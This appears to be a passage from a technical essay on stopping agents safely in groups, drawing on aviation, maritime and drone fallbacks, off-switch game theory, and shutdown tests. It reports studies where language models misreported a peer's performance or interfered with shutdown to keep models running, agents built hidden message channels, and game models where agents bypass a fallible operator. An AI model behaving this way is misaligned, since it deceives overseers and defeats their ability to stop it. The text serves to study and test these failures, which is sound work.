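- if the controller was steering the aircraft by radar, a direct line to the point the controller had named
- without an assigned route, the one the controller said to expect
- otherwise, the route in the flight plan

On each leg, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that leg. Suppose the last assigned altitude was 7,000 feet, the controller mentioned no other, and the next leg has a minimum of 9,000 feet. The pilot climbs to 9,000 feet for that leg, then descends back to 7,000. A controller who knows the clearance and the minimum for each leg can predict these altitudes without hearing from the pilot.

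The pilot also sets the aircraft's transponder, which answers radar, to 7600, the code for radio failure. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way. Only the silent aircraft has to follow the special rules, and the other pilots follow instructions as usual and may never know about the failure. This works because a controller can see the silent aircraft and talk to all the others, much as an operator could steer the rest of a fleet around a stopped robot.

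A drone that loses the link to its remote pilot also follows a plan prepared before take-off. It might circle, land, or fly back to where it started. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can report the lost link with the code 7400. But plans differ from drone to drone, so a controller has to know a particular drone's plan to predict its flight.

The cause of the failure matters here too, because one cause can cut off many drones at once. Returning to the starting point is a sensible fallback for one drone. But if a jammed radio band cuts off fifty drones from the same depot, and they all climb to the same height and head home, the fallback brings them together. A designer could give each drone its own height or arrival time, as with the staggered waits at the crossing.

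### Ships that cannot manoeuvre

A ship on the open sea has no controller to clear its path, so it has to signal directly to other ships. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel is "not under command" if exceptional circumstances leave it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require, and so unable to keep out of another vessel's way. It shows two red lights at night, visible from all directions, or two balls by day, in each case one above the other. Power-driven ships must keep out of its way.

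These lights don't show whether the engine or the rudder has failed, or how long the problem will last. But unlike the interruption flag, they come with a duty that the rules impose on other crews, so those crews don't need to know the cause.

A crew might show the lights just to avoid giving way. The definition forbids this because the vessel must be unable to comply, but a crew on another ship can't easily check. The rule also doesn't help when two disabled ships drift towards each other, because neither can give way.

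The definition is harder to apply to an autonomous ship. Suppose the ship loses contact with the people who control it from shore, but its engine, rudder and sensors still work. If its software can avoid other ships without their help, the ship can manoeuvre as the rules require, and the red lights would be misleading. If it depends on the people ashore to avoid collisions, it may well meet the definition. The definition is also hard to apply to a ship that an operator has ordered to stop, because the ship could often still move out of the way.

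The International Maritime Organization had planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with a mandatory one to follow. Drafts of the code include a fallback state, which a ship enters when it can't keep operating within its planned limits. They also keep the collision regulations in force. Entering a fallback state therefore shouldn't by itself entitle a ship to show the two red lights. It seems the designer has to work out, for each fallback, whether the ship can still keep clear of others.

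### How far the comparison carries

All of these arrangements depend on somebody seeing the stopped vehicle. The rear car must measure the gap and both speeds to keep its following distance. Controllers watch a silent aircraft on radar, and sailors look out for red lights. A software agent waiting for another to finish a task often has nothing comparable to look at. It may notice only that no reply has come, which would also happen if the other agent were just slow.

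A vehicle also can't stop instantly. In the worked example, the front car rolled on for 25 metres, which shortened the gap its follower needed. A program, however, can halt between one instruction and the next, which corresponds to an unlimited $b_{\max}$ in the formula. The last term then disappears, and the safe gap grows from 29 to 54 metres. The software counterpart of this larger gap would be an agent that never depends on its neighbour's next step, for example because it can undo its own half of a transaction. Such caution reduces speed, as it does on the road.

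Traffic law provides much of the remaining coordination. Waymo's cars could cross thousands of intersections with dark traffic signals because other drivers also knew how a four-way stop works. Two software agents from different companies may have no rule for which one takes over an unfinished task, even if they can exchange data. Their designers would have to agree on a rule and find somebody to enforce it.

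A self-driving car's software generally stays the same during a trip and the company changes it in later releases, so a series of stops on Saturday evening doesn't alter how the cars drive an hour later. After December, Waymo's engineers changed the cars so that they would ask for fewer confirmations. An agent that learned as it drove, and lost reward whenever it waited, might also have come to ask for fewer, but without anyone considering what the confirmations were for. The distortions that affect independent learners could still affect cars if a company trains its next release on recorded drives that include many stops.

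A stopped software agent is in some respects easier to deal with than a stopped vehicle, because there is nothing heavy to move and an operator may be able to restart it from a saved copy. But it can still block other agents if it holds something they need, such as exclusive access to a customer's record. A firefighter in San Francisco could get into a stalled car and move it, whereas a locked record stays locked unless the designer has set a time limit on the lock or given someone else the right to release it.

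## Whether agents have reasons to let each other be stopped

A neutral learning rule keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, and a traffic rule governs how it behaves near a stopped neighbour. But an agent that can foresee being stopped and estimate what it would lose may still have reasons to prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a single agent's best choice is to let a human turn it off.

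### Why an uncertain agent defers

Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The robot and its operator receive the same payoff, but only the operator knows which value is the true one. The robot has three options:

- **Act** at once and bypass the off switch. This is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Wait** and let the operator decide. She approves a good plan and stops a bad one, so this is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$.

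Waiting is best because the operator's decision reflects information that the robot lacks. If the plan is good with probability $q$, acting is worth $2q-1$ and waiting is worth $q$, so a robot with any doubt should wait. The advantage is small if the robot is nearly certain. At $q = 0.99$, waiting is worth 0.99 and acting is worth 0.98.

Human error can therefore easily tip the balance. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $q(1-e) - (1-q)e = q - e$, and the robot waits only if

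$$e \le \min(q,\; 1-q)$$

A robot that is 90% sure of its plan will bypass an operator who is wrong more than 10% of the time. Delay has the same effect as error, so if waiting lowers the robot's payoff by $k$, the left-hand side becomes $e + k$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) likewise finds that whether a robot defers essentially depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. Both are the robot's beliefs, so an overconfident robot with a harmful plan bypasses its operator as readily as a robot that is right.

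### When the operator cannot see what the robot sees

The basic game assumes that the operator knows the plan's value. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which both sides have only part of the information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports their finding that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

For example, in a simple case not taken from the paper, a robot can see that an aisle is clear, but the operator's camera shows an obstacle. If the robot waits for her decision, she stops it and both get a payoff of 0. If it bypasses her, both get 1, which is the outcome she would have chosen if she had seen that the aisle was clear.

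A convention could solve this. If the robot always switches itself off when it sees that a plan is bad, the operator can infer from its waiting that the plan is good, and approve it. But she would be approving plans only because the robot proposed them, and her switch would no longer protect anyone from a mistaken robot.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate objectives is enough to guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' one-round game, without relying on the agent's uncertainty. In its test, a switch works if the agent ends up off after it waits and the human replies "off". The test covers only the agent's own switch, so a designer who also wanted the agent to respect its neighbours' switches would have to add them.

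### Two agents with one supervisor

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two agents. Each can make one of two moves, α or β, or ask the human to choose between them. The agents are unsure which of several payoff tables applies, and they believe the human picks the best available option with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The human follows this pattern and doesn't plan strategically. The paper calls the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

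In one of their examples, two industrial robots are unsure which resource each should process. They share one payoff. In the first table, the best outcome is for robot 1 to play α and robot 2 to play β, and in the second it is the reverse. Written in the order αα, αβ, βα, ββ, the payoffs are (3, 4, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 4, 2). If the robots consider the tables equally likely and the human is always right, the expected payoffs are:

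| | Robot 2 plays α | Robot 2 plays β | Robot 2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 plays α** | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Robot 1 plays β** | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Robot 1 asks** | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |

If the human never errs, asking is the best choice for each robot whatever the other does. If the human is fallible, two robots that both ask get $1 + 3p$ on average, and a robot that plays α while the other asks gets $2 + 1.5p$. Asking is therefore better if $p$ is above two thirds, and the same threshold applies when the other robot plays α or β.

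The agents behave less predictably when their interests may conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues combine a payoff table without conflict with one in which one agent can always gain by changing its move, as with the sweeping robot and the forklift. For some beliefs, an agent then becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. They call this result counterintuitive. It may come partly from how they calculate the payoffs. If both agents ask a rational human, the calculation gives each agent its maximum of 4 from the conflict table, but no pair of moves can give them both 4 because the payoffs in that table always add up to 5.

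The second model has an attacker and a defender, as in computer network security. Only the defender can ask the human, who sees the attacker's move before answering. The attacker doesn't know the defender can ask. If the human is always right, the defender asks whenever it has any doubt about which move is better. If the human answers at random, asking is never better than the defender's best independent move. If the human always picks the worse move, the defender never asks.

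Between these extremes, the general condition reduces to the single-robot condition if the stakes are always ±1. A defender that is 70% sure of its move asks the human only if it expects the human to be right more than 70% of the time. Dable-Heath and colleagues warn that defenders are likely to ask less when there are more attackers and more possible moves, because the human's answer is then less informative. They also point out that a defender that asks before every move is hardly autonomous.

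### Agents that defer alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents who would each be willing to defer when alone can still refuse as a pair. The paper appeared in May 2026 in the proceedings of AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents.

Each agent decides whether to act, wait or switch itself off. They choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. Let $u_1$ be the payoff if only agent 1 acts, $u_2$ the payoff if only agent 2 acts, and $f(u_1, u_2)$ the payoff if both do. The human knows these values but makes mistakes, especially when the options are close. With one agent, she approves a plan worth $u$ with probability

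$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta} + 1}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $\beta$ measures her irrationality. At $\beta = 1$, she approves a plan worth 1 only 73% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief about its plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent defers alone exactly when $|\mu| \le \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, it defers alone if it expects the plan to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

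The paper defines a group as corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to wait, and if no agent strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting in any equilibrium. The definition covers only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so $f(u_1, u_2) = 0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager has $\beta = 1$. In each cell of this table, the first number is the payoff that agent 1 expects and the second is the payoff that agent 2 expects:

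| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so it would defer to the manager if it were acting alone. The same is true of agent 2. But agent 2 always does better by waiting than by scrapping, so agent 1 can rule out scrapping. Whether agent 2 waits or launches, agent 1 does better to launch. Agent 2 can work this out too, and its best response is also to launch (0.10 against 0.03). Both therefore launch without asking the manager, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

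Agent 1 launches because the manager might otherwise run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Running its own campaign at the same time takes 40% of the budget away from campaign 2.

The agents' expectations alone cause the failure, without any communication. A promise wouldn't prevent it, because agent 1 gains by launching even if it is certain that agent 2 will wait. Sharing evidence might help. The model keeps the agents' beliefs fixed, even though each knows that the other disagrees about both campaigns. If both adopted the average of their estimates, they would expect 0 from each campaign, and with the same uncertainty as before, both would wait.

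For other beliefs, the game has two equilibria, one in which both agents wait and one in which both act. A convention of waiting, agreed in advance, could then be enough.

### When deference survives in a group

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that two agents that each defer when alone will defer together if their contributions add up, that is, if $f(u_1, u_2) = u_1 + u_2$. Whatever agent 2 does then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it cancels when agent 1 compares them. The result holds for any number of agents.

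Even a small bonus for running both plans can make an agent act without asking. Suppose agent 1 expects its plan to be worth 0.4, which is within the range where it waits. If agent 2 acts and running both plans adds a bonus of 0.15, agent 1's action is worth 0.55 on average. That is above the limit of 0.5, so agent 1 acts without asking.

This is an instance of a general test. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 adds $z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$ to the payoff by acting too. Agent 1 defers if a single agent whose plan had value $z$ would defer. In the advertising example, $z$ has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for deferring is 0.16 and agent 1 doesn't defer.

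The test also shows how much the failure depends on human error. Waiting could never hurt if the manager were perfectly rational, because it would only give her more outcomes to choose from and she would always pick the best one. In the example, agent 2 expects its launch to add 0.576 to the payoff if agent 1 launches, with a variance of 0.72. It therefore prefers to wait once $\beta$ falls below 0.625, and it is then no longer an equilibrium for both agents to launch. At $\beta = 0.625$, the manager still wrongly refuses a plan worth 1 about 17% of the time, compared with 27% at $\beta = 1$. Having better-informed operators would therefore do a lot to prevent this failure.

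Agrawal and colleagues suggest that designers could also make the agents' contributions nearly additive, penalize each agent for its effects on the others, or reward agents for waiting together. Which of these is practical may depend on the task. For example, two delivery robots contribute almost independently when they work on separate floors, but not when they carry a shelf together. Agrawal and colleagues leave a full analysis of larger groups with non-additive payoffs to future work. Dable-Heath and colleagues ask whether learning agents could "learn their way" out of the region where they defer.

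### A stake in the neighbour's work

In both multi-agent models, each agent decides only whether to bypass its own switch. But Bob's car could also keep Adam from using his switch. The arithmetic of the off-switch game can be extended to that case.

Suppose robot $b$ has a plan that is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and robot $a$ can either leave $b$'s switch alone or block it. Robot $a$ also gains $s$ whenever $b$ runs, for instance because $b$ brings it parts, and the operator ignores this gain. If the operator is always right, $a$ expects $(1+s)/2$ from leaving the switch alone and $s$ from blocking it, so it leaves the switch alone as long as $s$ is below 1. If she is wrong with probability $e$, the condition becomes

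$$e < \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If $a$ has no stake in $b$'s work, it tolerates an operator who is wrong up to half the time. With $s = 0.5$ it tolerates errors up to 25% of the time, and with $s = 0.9$ only up to 5%. The designer could remove this stake by also rewarding $a$ with $s$ when the operator stops $b$. A much larger reward would give $a$ a reason to provoke stops.

### Language models and the shutdown of another model

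Experiments with language models test whether an agent will accept another agent's shutdown when no formula determines its choice. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses ran the first such study in 2026. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they tested seven models in a fictional company. Each model had to assess another AI model or manage its files, and doing the task faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions didn't mention protecting the other model.

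All seven models sometimes acted to keep the other model running, for example by misreporting its performance. They did so more often if the records described it as a trusted collaborator. The highest rate Kahn reports is 99.7%, for Gemini 3 Flash with a trusted peer. Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. An operator can deal with an open refusal more easily than with a false report.

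A peer's presence also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with it in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a peer, and in 1% when it didn't. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes protecting other models as the third of three stages, after resisting retraining and resisting replacement. It uses the stages to organize the findings and doesn't claim that individual models pass through them.

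*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study with five models and 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed the most, in places by more than 20 points. When the original team ran that model again with the same setup, the new results also differed from the published ones. The replication suggests the developer may have changed the model's service in the meantime. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current system will behave.

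The replication also changed one factor at a time:

- **Model size.** Within one family of models, larger models tended to protect their peers less, though not at every step up in size.
- **Reasoning effort.** More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.
- **Training stage.** In a small open model, the combined rate barely changed over three stages of training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the model shifted from one kind of interference to another. A test that looked for only one kind could have wrongly suggested an improvement.

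Another language model scored some of the transcripts in both studies, which could introduce errors. The models in these experiments learned about their peers from files, instructions or stored memories, so they could act on a peer's behalf without receiving a message from it.

### Rival explanations

To test whether AI models are especially loyal to other AI models, the replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, with no significant difference. This counts against a special loyalty and fits another explanation the original team considered, that safety training gives models too broad an idea of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's objection that the shutdown would be unethical also fits that explanation.

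Models may also be playing a role from fiction, which contains many machines that save each other. A scenario with a made-up company and a doomed colleague could prompt a model to continue such a story. The original team also ran scenarios in a more realistic setting, using software that companies use to deploy agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently protected its peer. However, the model may still have recognized the scenario as a familiar story.

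Conflicting instructions explain much of the evidence that models resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models working through maths problems were told partway that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the request clearer. Thorstad concludes that such results are not strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

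The protection of peers is harder to explain this way. In the replication, the model noticed a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going against them in 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misbehaviour. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, but these models don't seem to have misread the task.

Task completion is another possible motive. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* distinguishes avoiding shutdown to finish the current task from a general drive for self-preservation. The task motive fits the maths experiment well, but not the peer experiments, where the model had to depart from its task to protect the other. It could matter more in practice, because an agent that needs its neighbour's output to finish a job has a reason to keep that neighbour running, like robot $a$ with its parts.

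The off-switch game offers a partial explanation. A good record is evidence that a peer is useful, and an agent that is confident of a peer's value has less reason to defer to a human who wants to stop that peer. But this doesn't explain why the models also somewhat protected peers with bad records. Neither study measured what the models believed about the operator's judgement. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way.

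Most of the models in both studies already have successors, which developers may have trained to respond differently. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests newer models on requests for their own shutdown and lets them verify that a request is genuine. An operator can reduce the risk without knowing its cause by not letting one agent's shutdown depend on another's report or cooperation. In the peer experiments, the tested model could protect the other model only because its task gave it control over the scores or files that determined whether the other would be shut down.

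## Testing a group before relying on its off switches

After choosing a learning rule, a fallback behaviour and a signal, a designer still has to test whether they work together. The order of the tests matters. For example, if the agents have a hidden channel, good results in every later test may depend on messages that nobody knew about. The tests therefore start with isolation, followed by learning, then stops, and finally stops with faulty signals.

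### Checking that the agents are isolated

Two programs can communicate through anything that one can change and the other can read, such as a log or a cache. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had sent over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they set up in a shared software repository. The designer should list all such resources, then test whether the agents can communicate through anything not on the list.

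In a simulator, a tester can fix the random seeds, have agent $a$ replay a recorded sequence of actions, and change only something private to $a$, such as its next destination. Agent $b$ should then behave exactly as before. The replay is necessary because $b$ may be allowed to see $a$ move, and a new destination would normally change how $a$ moves. If $b$ still behaves differently, it is getting information about the destination some other way.

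Language models often give different outputs on different runs, so this comparison may not work for them. The designer can instead give $a$ a random six-digit code and search $b$'s files and outputs for it, though this would miss a disguised message. Either way, the agents should have a hard task during the test, because an agent that succeeds alone has little reason to look for help.

A leak usually means the agents need separate copies of some shared resource. If the designer leaves the channel open, the agents may be able to agree on a strategy, which the theorem for joint action learners assumes they can't do.

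### Training matched groups

The second test compares groups trained with and without interruptions from the same random seeds. Each source of randomness needs its own seed. If the operator's button presses and an agent's exploration share one stream of random numbers, a single extra press changes all the exploration that follows. Even with separate seeds, the two groups visit different states after the first override, so the designer needs many pairs of runs.

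It helps to test single updates before whole training runs. A tester can start from saved tables, a state and an agent's recorded action, then generate the next table many times with $\theta = 0$ and again with $\theta = 0.9$. The two distributions of next tables should match. The matching game is a good first case because an independent learner without an interruption flag must fail the test there, so if it passes, the test is faulty.

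The simulated operator must also react to what the agents do. If Adam braked at random, Bob's car would gain nothing by following closely, and the test would miss the problem it was meant to find.

After training, the designer switches the interruptions off in both groups and compares them:

| What differs | What to change |
|---|---|
| The same step leads to different updates | The learning rule, or a missing or unreliable interruption flag |
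| The values agree but the agents choose different actions | How the agents predict their neighbours |
| Single updates agree but the groups reach different equilibria | The fallback behaviour, or how long the group explores |

Suppose 20 uninterrupted groups all settle on the better match, but 6 of their 20 interrupted counterparts settle on the worse one. If interruptions had no effect, the uninterrupted group in each of those six differing pairs would be equally likely to have the better or the worse match. The probability that all six pairs would differ in the same direction is $2 \times 0.5^6$, or about 3%, so the interruptions probably had an effect. With only five pairs of runs, this probability would be at least 6%, even if every pair differed in the same direction.

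Apparently nobody has published a test that interrupts one of several learning agents and then checks what the others have learned. The best-known interruption test, the off-switch task in AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017), has one agent. The paper left out multi-agent problems because they were harder to specify as gridworlds.

In that task, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Without an interruption, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the detour to disable the interruption takes 12 steps and earns 38, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). But half of the time, an interruption holds the agent on the direct route until the episode ends at 100 steps. The direct route then earns $0.5 \times 42 - 0.5 \times 100 = -29$ points on average, so the agent has a strong reason to take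 the detour.

The safety score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores 42 and the detour 38. Leike and colleagues call this score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. They trained each agent from 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. Someone assessing an off switch should keep every run, since the dropped runs may contain the failures.

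*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses the task, as part of a set of gridworlds for language models. A version with two agents and one off switch should be feasible, because *Biologically and economically aligned multi-objective multi-agent AI safety benchmarks* (2024) extends the original code to several agents and describes existing gridworlds as easy to adapt.

### Stopping each agent alone

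The third test starts with one agent at a time. For language models, the most thorough published test of this kind is *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026. *ShutdownMod* cut off records of ordinary software tasks partway through, inserted a request to shut down, and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's signature. The study tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six versions of the request inserted at ten points each, for a total of 63,000 trials.

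The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. On the other two sets of tasks, most of the models that failed to comply issued another command without refusing the request. A tester should record what an agent does after a stop request as well as what it replies.

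*ShutdownMod* tests each model alone and blocks the commands it issues, so nothing else depends on whether it stops. It can't detect an agent that prevents its operator from sending the request, which is how Bob's car defeated Adam's brake. The studies of how agents respond to another agent's shutdown come closer to that problem, but they don't test what happens to a working group when one member halts.

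An operator may also want to intervene without shutting an agent down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating or terminating it. Each intervention needs its own trials, because a neighbouring agent may cope with a terminated agent but still collide with a slow one.

### What to measure in the rest of the group

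The trial has to continue after an agent is stopped. In *DeCoNav-Act* (2026), a benchmark for teams of robots, one robot's failure doesn't end its teammate's run unless the teammate depends on it. The evaluators repeat a run only if the computer or simulator failed for reasons unrelated to the robots' decisions, and they log every repeat. Without such a rule, a tester could mistake a real failure for a technical fault and run the trial again until it passed.

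A useful measure is the share of trials with at least one collision. If a robot hits a stopped neighbour from behind, the robots follow too closely or the fallback brakes too hard. If it hits a neighbour that has just restarted, the rule for releasing robots is faulty.

**Deadlocks.** *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes a deadlock, in which no robot can act, from a livelock, in which robots keep reacting to each other without making progress. A tester who looks only for motionless robots will miss livelocks, so it is safer to record a failure whenever no robot completes a task for some fixed time. The remedy is a better convention for how robots respond to stopped neighbours. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026), for example, the system fences off the area around a faulty warehouse robot. Robots whose paths don't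 cross the area carry on, and others can drive round its edge and rejoin their routes.

The **time to a safe state** runs from the button press until the stopped agent and everyone affected by it are safe. The longest time seen in a test may not be the longest possible, so calculating an upper limit is also useful. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) bounds how many steps each robot needs to come to rest. It also checks the stopping paths of two robots together, because paths that are each safe alone may still cross. If the measured time is too long, the designer can lower the speed limit or choose a simpler fallback.

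**Work lost** includes tasks that the stop undid as well as tasks it delayed. The evaluators in *DeCoNav-Act* can cancel a completed goal if a later action spoils it. A large loss suggests the agents need smaller tasks or a way to undo half-finished ones. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the environment responsible for reversing an agent's effects when necessary, so the test should include their part too.

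### Two experiments with failing teammates

Some researchers have disabled one member of a team to see how the others perform. In *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave two agents 20 steps to touch two buttons on a 10 by 10 grid. Each agent saw only its own position. The researchers trained the pair with QMIX, which uses information about the whole team during training but lets each agent act on its own observations afterwards.

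The pair learned to touch one button each. When the researchers made one agent stand still, the other touched its own button and then wandered, because it couldn't tell that its partner had stopped. In a pair trained with occasional failures, the working agent touched both buttons. In the first pair, the agents didn't collide and the working one kept moving, so the unfinished task was the only sign of the failure.

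Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, also looked for the worst moment to disable an agent. During training, a separate learner chose which agent would malfunction and when, and was penalized for each malfunction. On a simulated road network with four to six agents, it concentrated the malfunctions at junctions and where vehicles enter or leave. Teams trained this way had collisions in fewer episodes than teams trained with QMIX alone. The results are averaged over three training runs, which is few for a claim about safety.

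A tester can use the same kind of search to find dangerous stops that random timing would rarely produce. The tester also needs random trials to estimate how often stops go wrong in ordinary use, because a search that finds no dangerous stops is little evidence of that rate.

### How many trials are enough

If a stop fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

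$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. A single failure raises it to about 1.6%. The tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

A bound of 1% may not be good enough. If operators stop robots 20 times a day and 1% of stops end in a collision, there is a collision every five days on average.

Rare combinations of stops need separate trials. Suppose each of ten robots is stopped 1% of the time, independently of the others. Any given pair is stopped together 0.01% of the time, so 300 trials at random moments have only a 3% chance of including a moment when both are stopped. Dividing the 300 trials equally among the 45 possible pairs gives each pair about seven. If none of the seven fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on that pair's failure rate is still about 35%.

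| Agents | Single stops | Pairs | All at once | Trials at 300 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1 | 16,800 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 1 | 1,515,300 |

Even 300 trials of each combination don't give 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. For ten agents, that takes about 700 failure-free trials of each of the 56 combinations, or about 39,000 in total, which is feasible in a simulator but not in a warehouse. The designer can reduce the number by treating identical robots in equivalent positions as one case or, if it's known which robots can affect each other, by testing only those pairs.

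The formula also requires independent trials. Running a deterministic simulation 300 times from one seed gives one result, not 300. *ShutdownMod* has a less obvious version of this problem. In tests without signature checks, Grok 4.6 complied with all 300 requests on one set of tasks, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for its failure rate. The paper calculates this interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, which can't produce a failure when none was observed. With 300 independent trials, the upper bound would be about 1%. But the 300 requests covered only 50 tasks, with six requests each. If the model's six responses to a task always agreed, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 5.8%.

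### Repeating the stops with faulty signals

The fourth test repeats the third with signals that arrive late, get lost or are false. Under the permission-to-run scheme, for instance, the tester would block the permissions and check that each robot stops within its limit. If a robot keeps going, its time-out is too long or something other than the operator's system is renewing its permission. If robots often stop when they should be running, the time-out is too short for the gaps in reception.

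The tester has to confirm that each fault occurred. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between language-model agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. They compared each original message with what arrived, and set aside runs that ended before the fault could take effect, because these could otherwise count as successes. If only half of 300 planned faults occur and the tester sees no failures, the results support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

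About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of a problem, but the share was 76% when part of a message was missing. Zhou and colleagues also found that a group's layout mattered much more than its choice of model. When faults occurred, groups with a flat layout completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for groups arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy, mainly because agents in the flat groups could get missing information another way. These agents depend on exchanging messages, so the percentages don't apply to agents that can't. But a robot that can see both its neighbour and its neighbour's stop lamp has a similar second source of information.

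A short delay can lengthen a run by far more than the delay itself. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software. Over 30 tasks with five runs each, runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation in running time. A tester who reported only the median would miss the slow runs.

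False stop signals need separate trials, because an agent that obeys every stop request will do well in all the other trials. *ShutdownMod* hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Without a way to check signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. But Qwen also ignored 47.5% of the operator's requests on the same set of tasks. When it could check signatures, it ignored 11.7% of the operator's requests. The study doesn't report how often models that could check signatures obeyed hidden requests.

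For robots, the tester should also make a running robot appear stopped. If a neighbour then moves into the running robot's path, it is relying too heavily on the signal. It should wait until it can see that the way is clear.

### Why a passed test is not a proof

Dynamic safe interruptibility has to hold for every trigger, every interruption policy and every possible set of tables, but a test covers only some of them. Leike and colleagues note that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists.

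No test can show whether the exploration condition holds, because the condition concerns what happens over an endless run. In the earlier example of one agent whose operator always presses the button, the corrected schedule leads the agent to try its neglected action only about seven times in its first million visits to a state. If the agent stopped exploring after that, the record up to then would look the same. A designer has to establish the condition from the schedule's formula.

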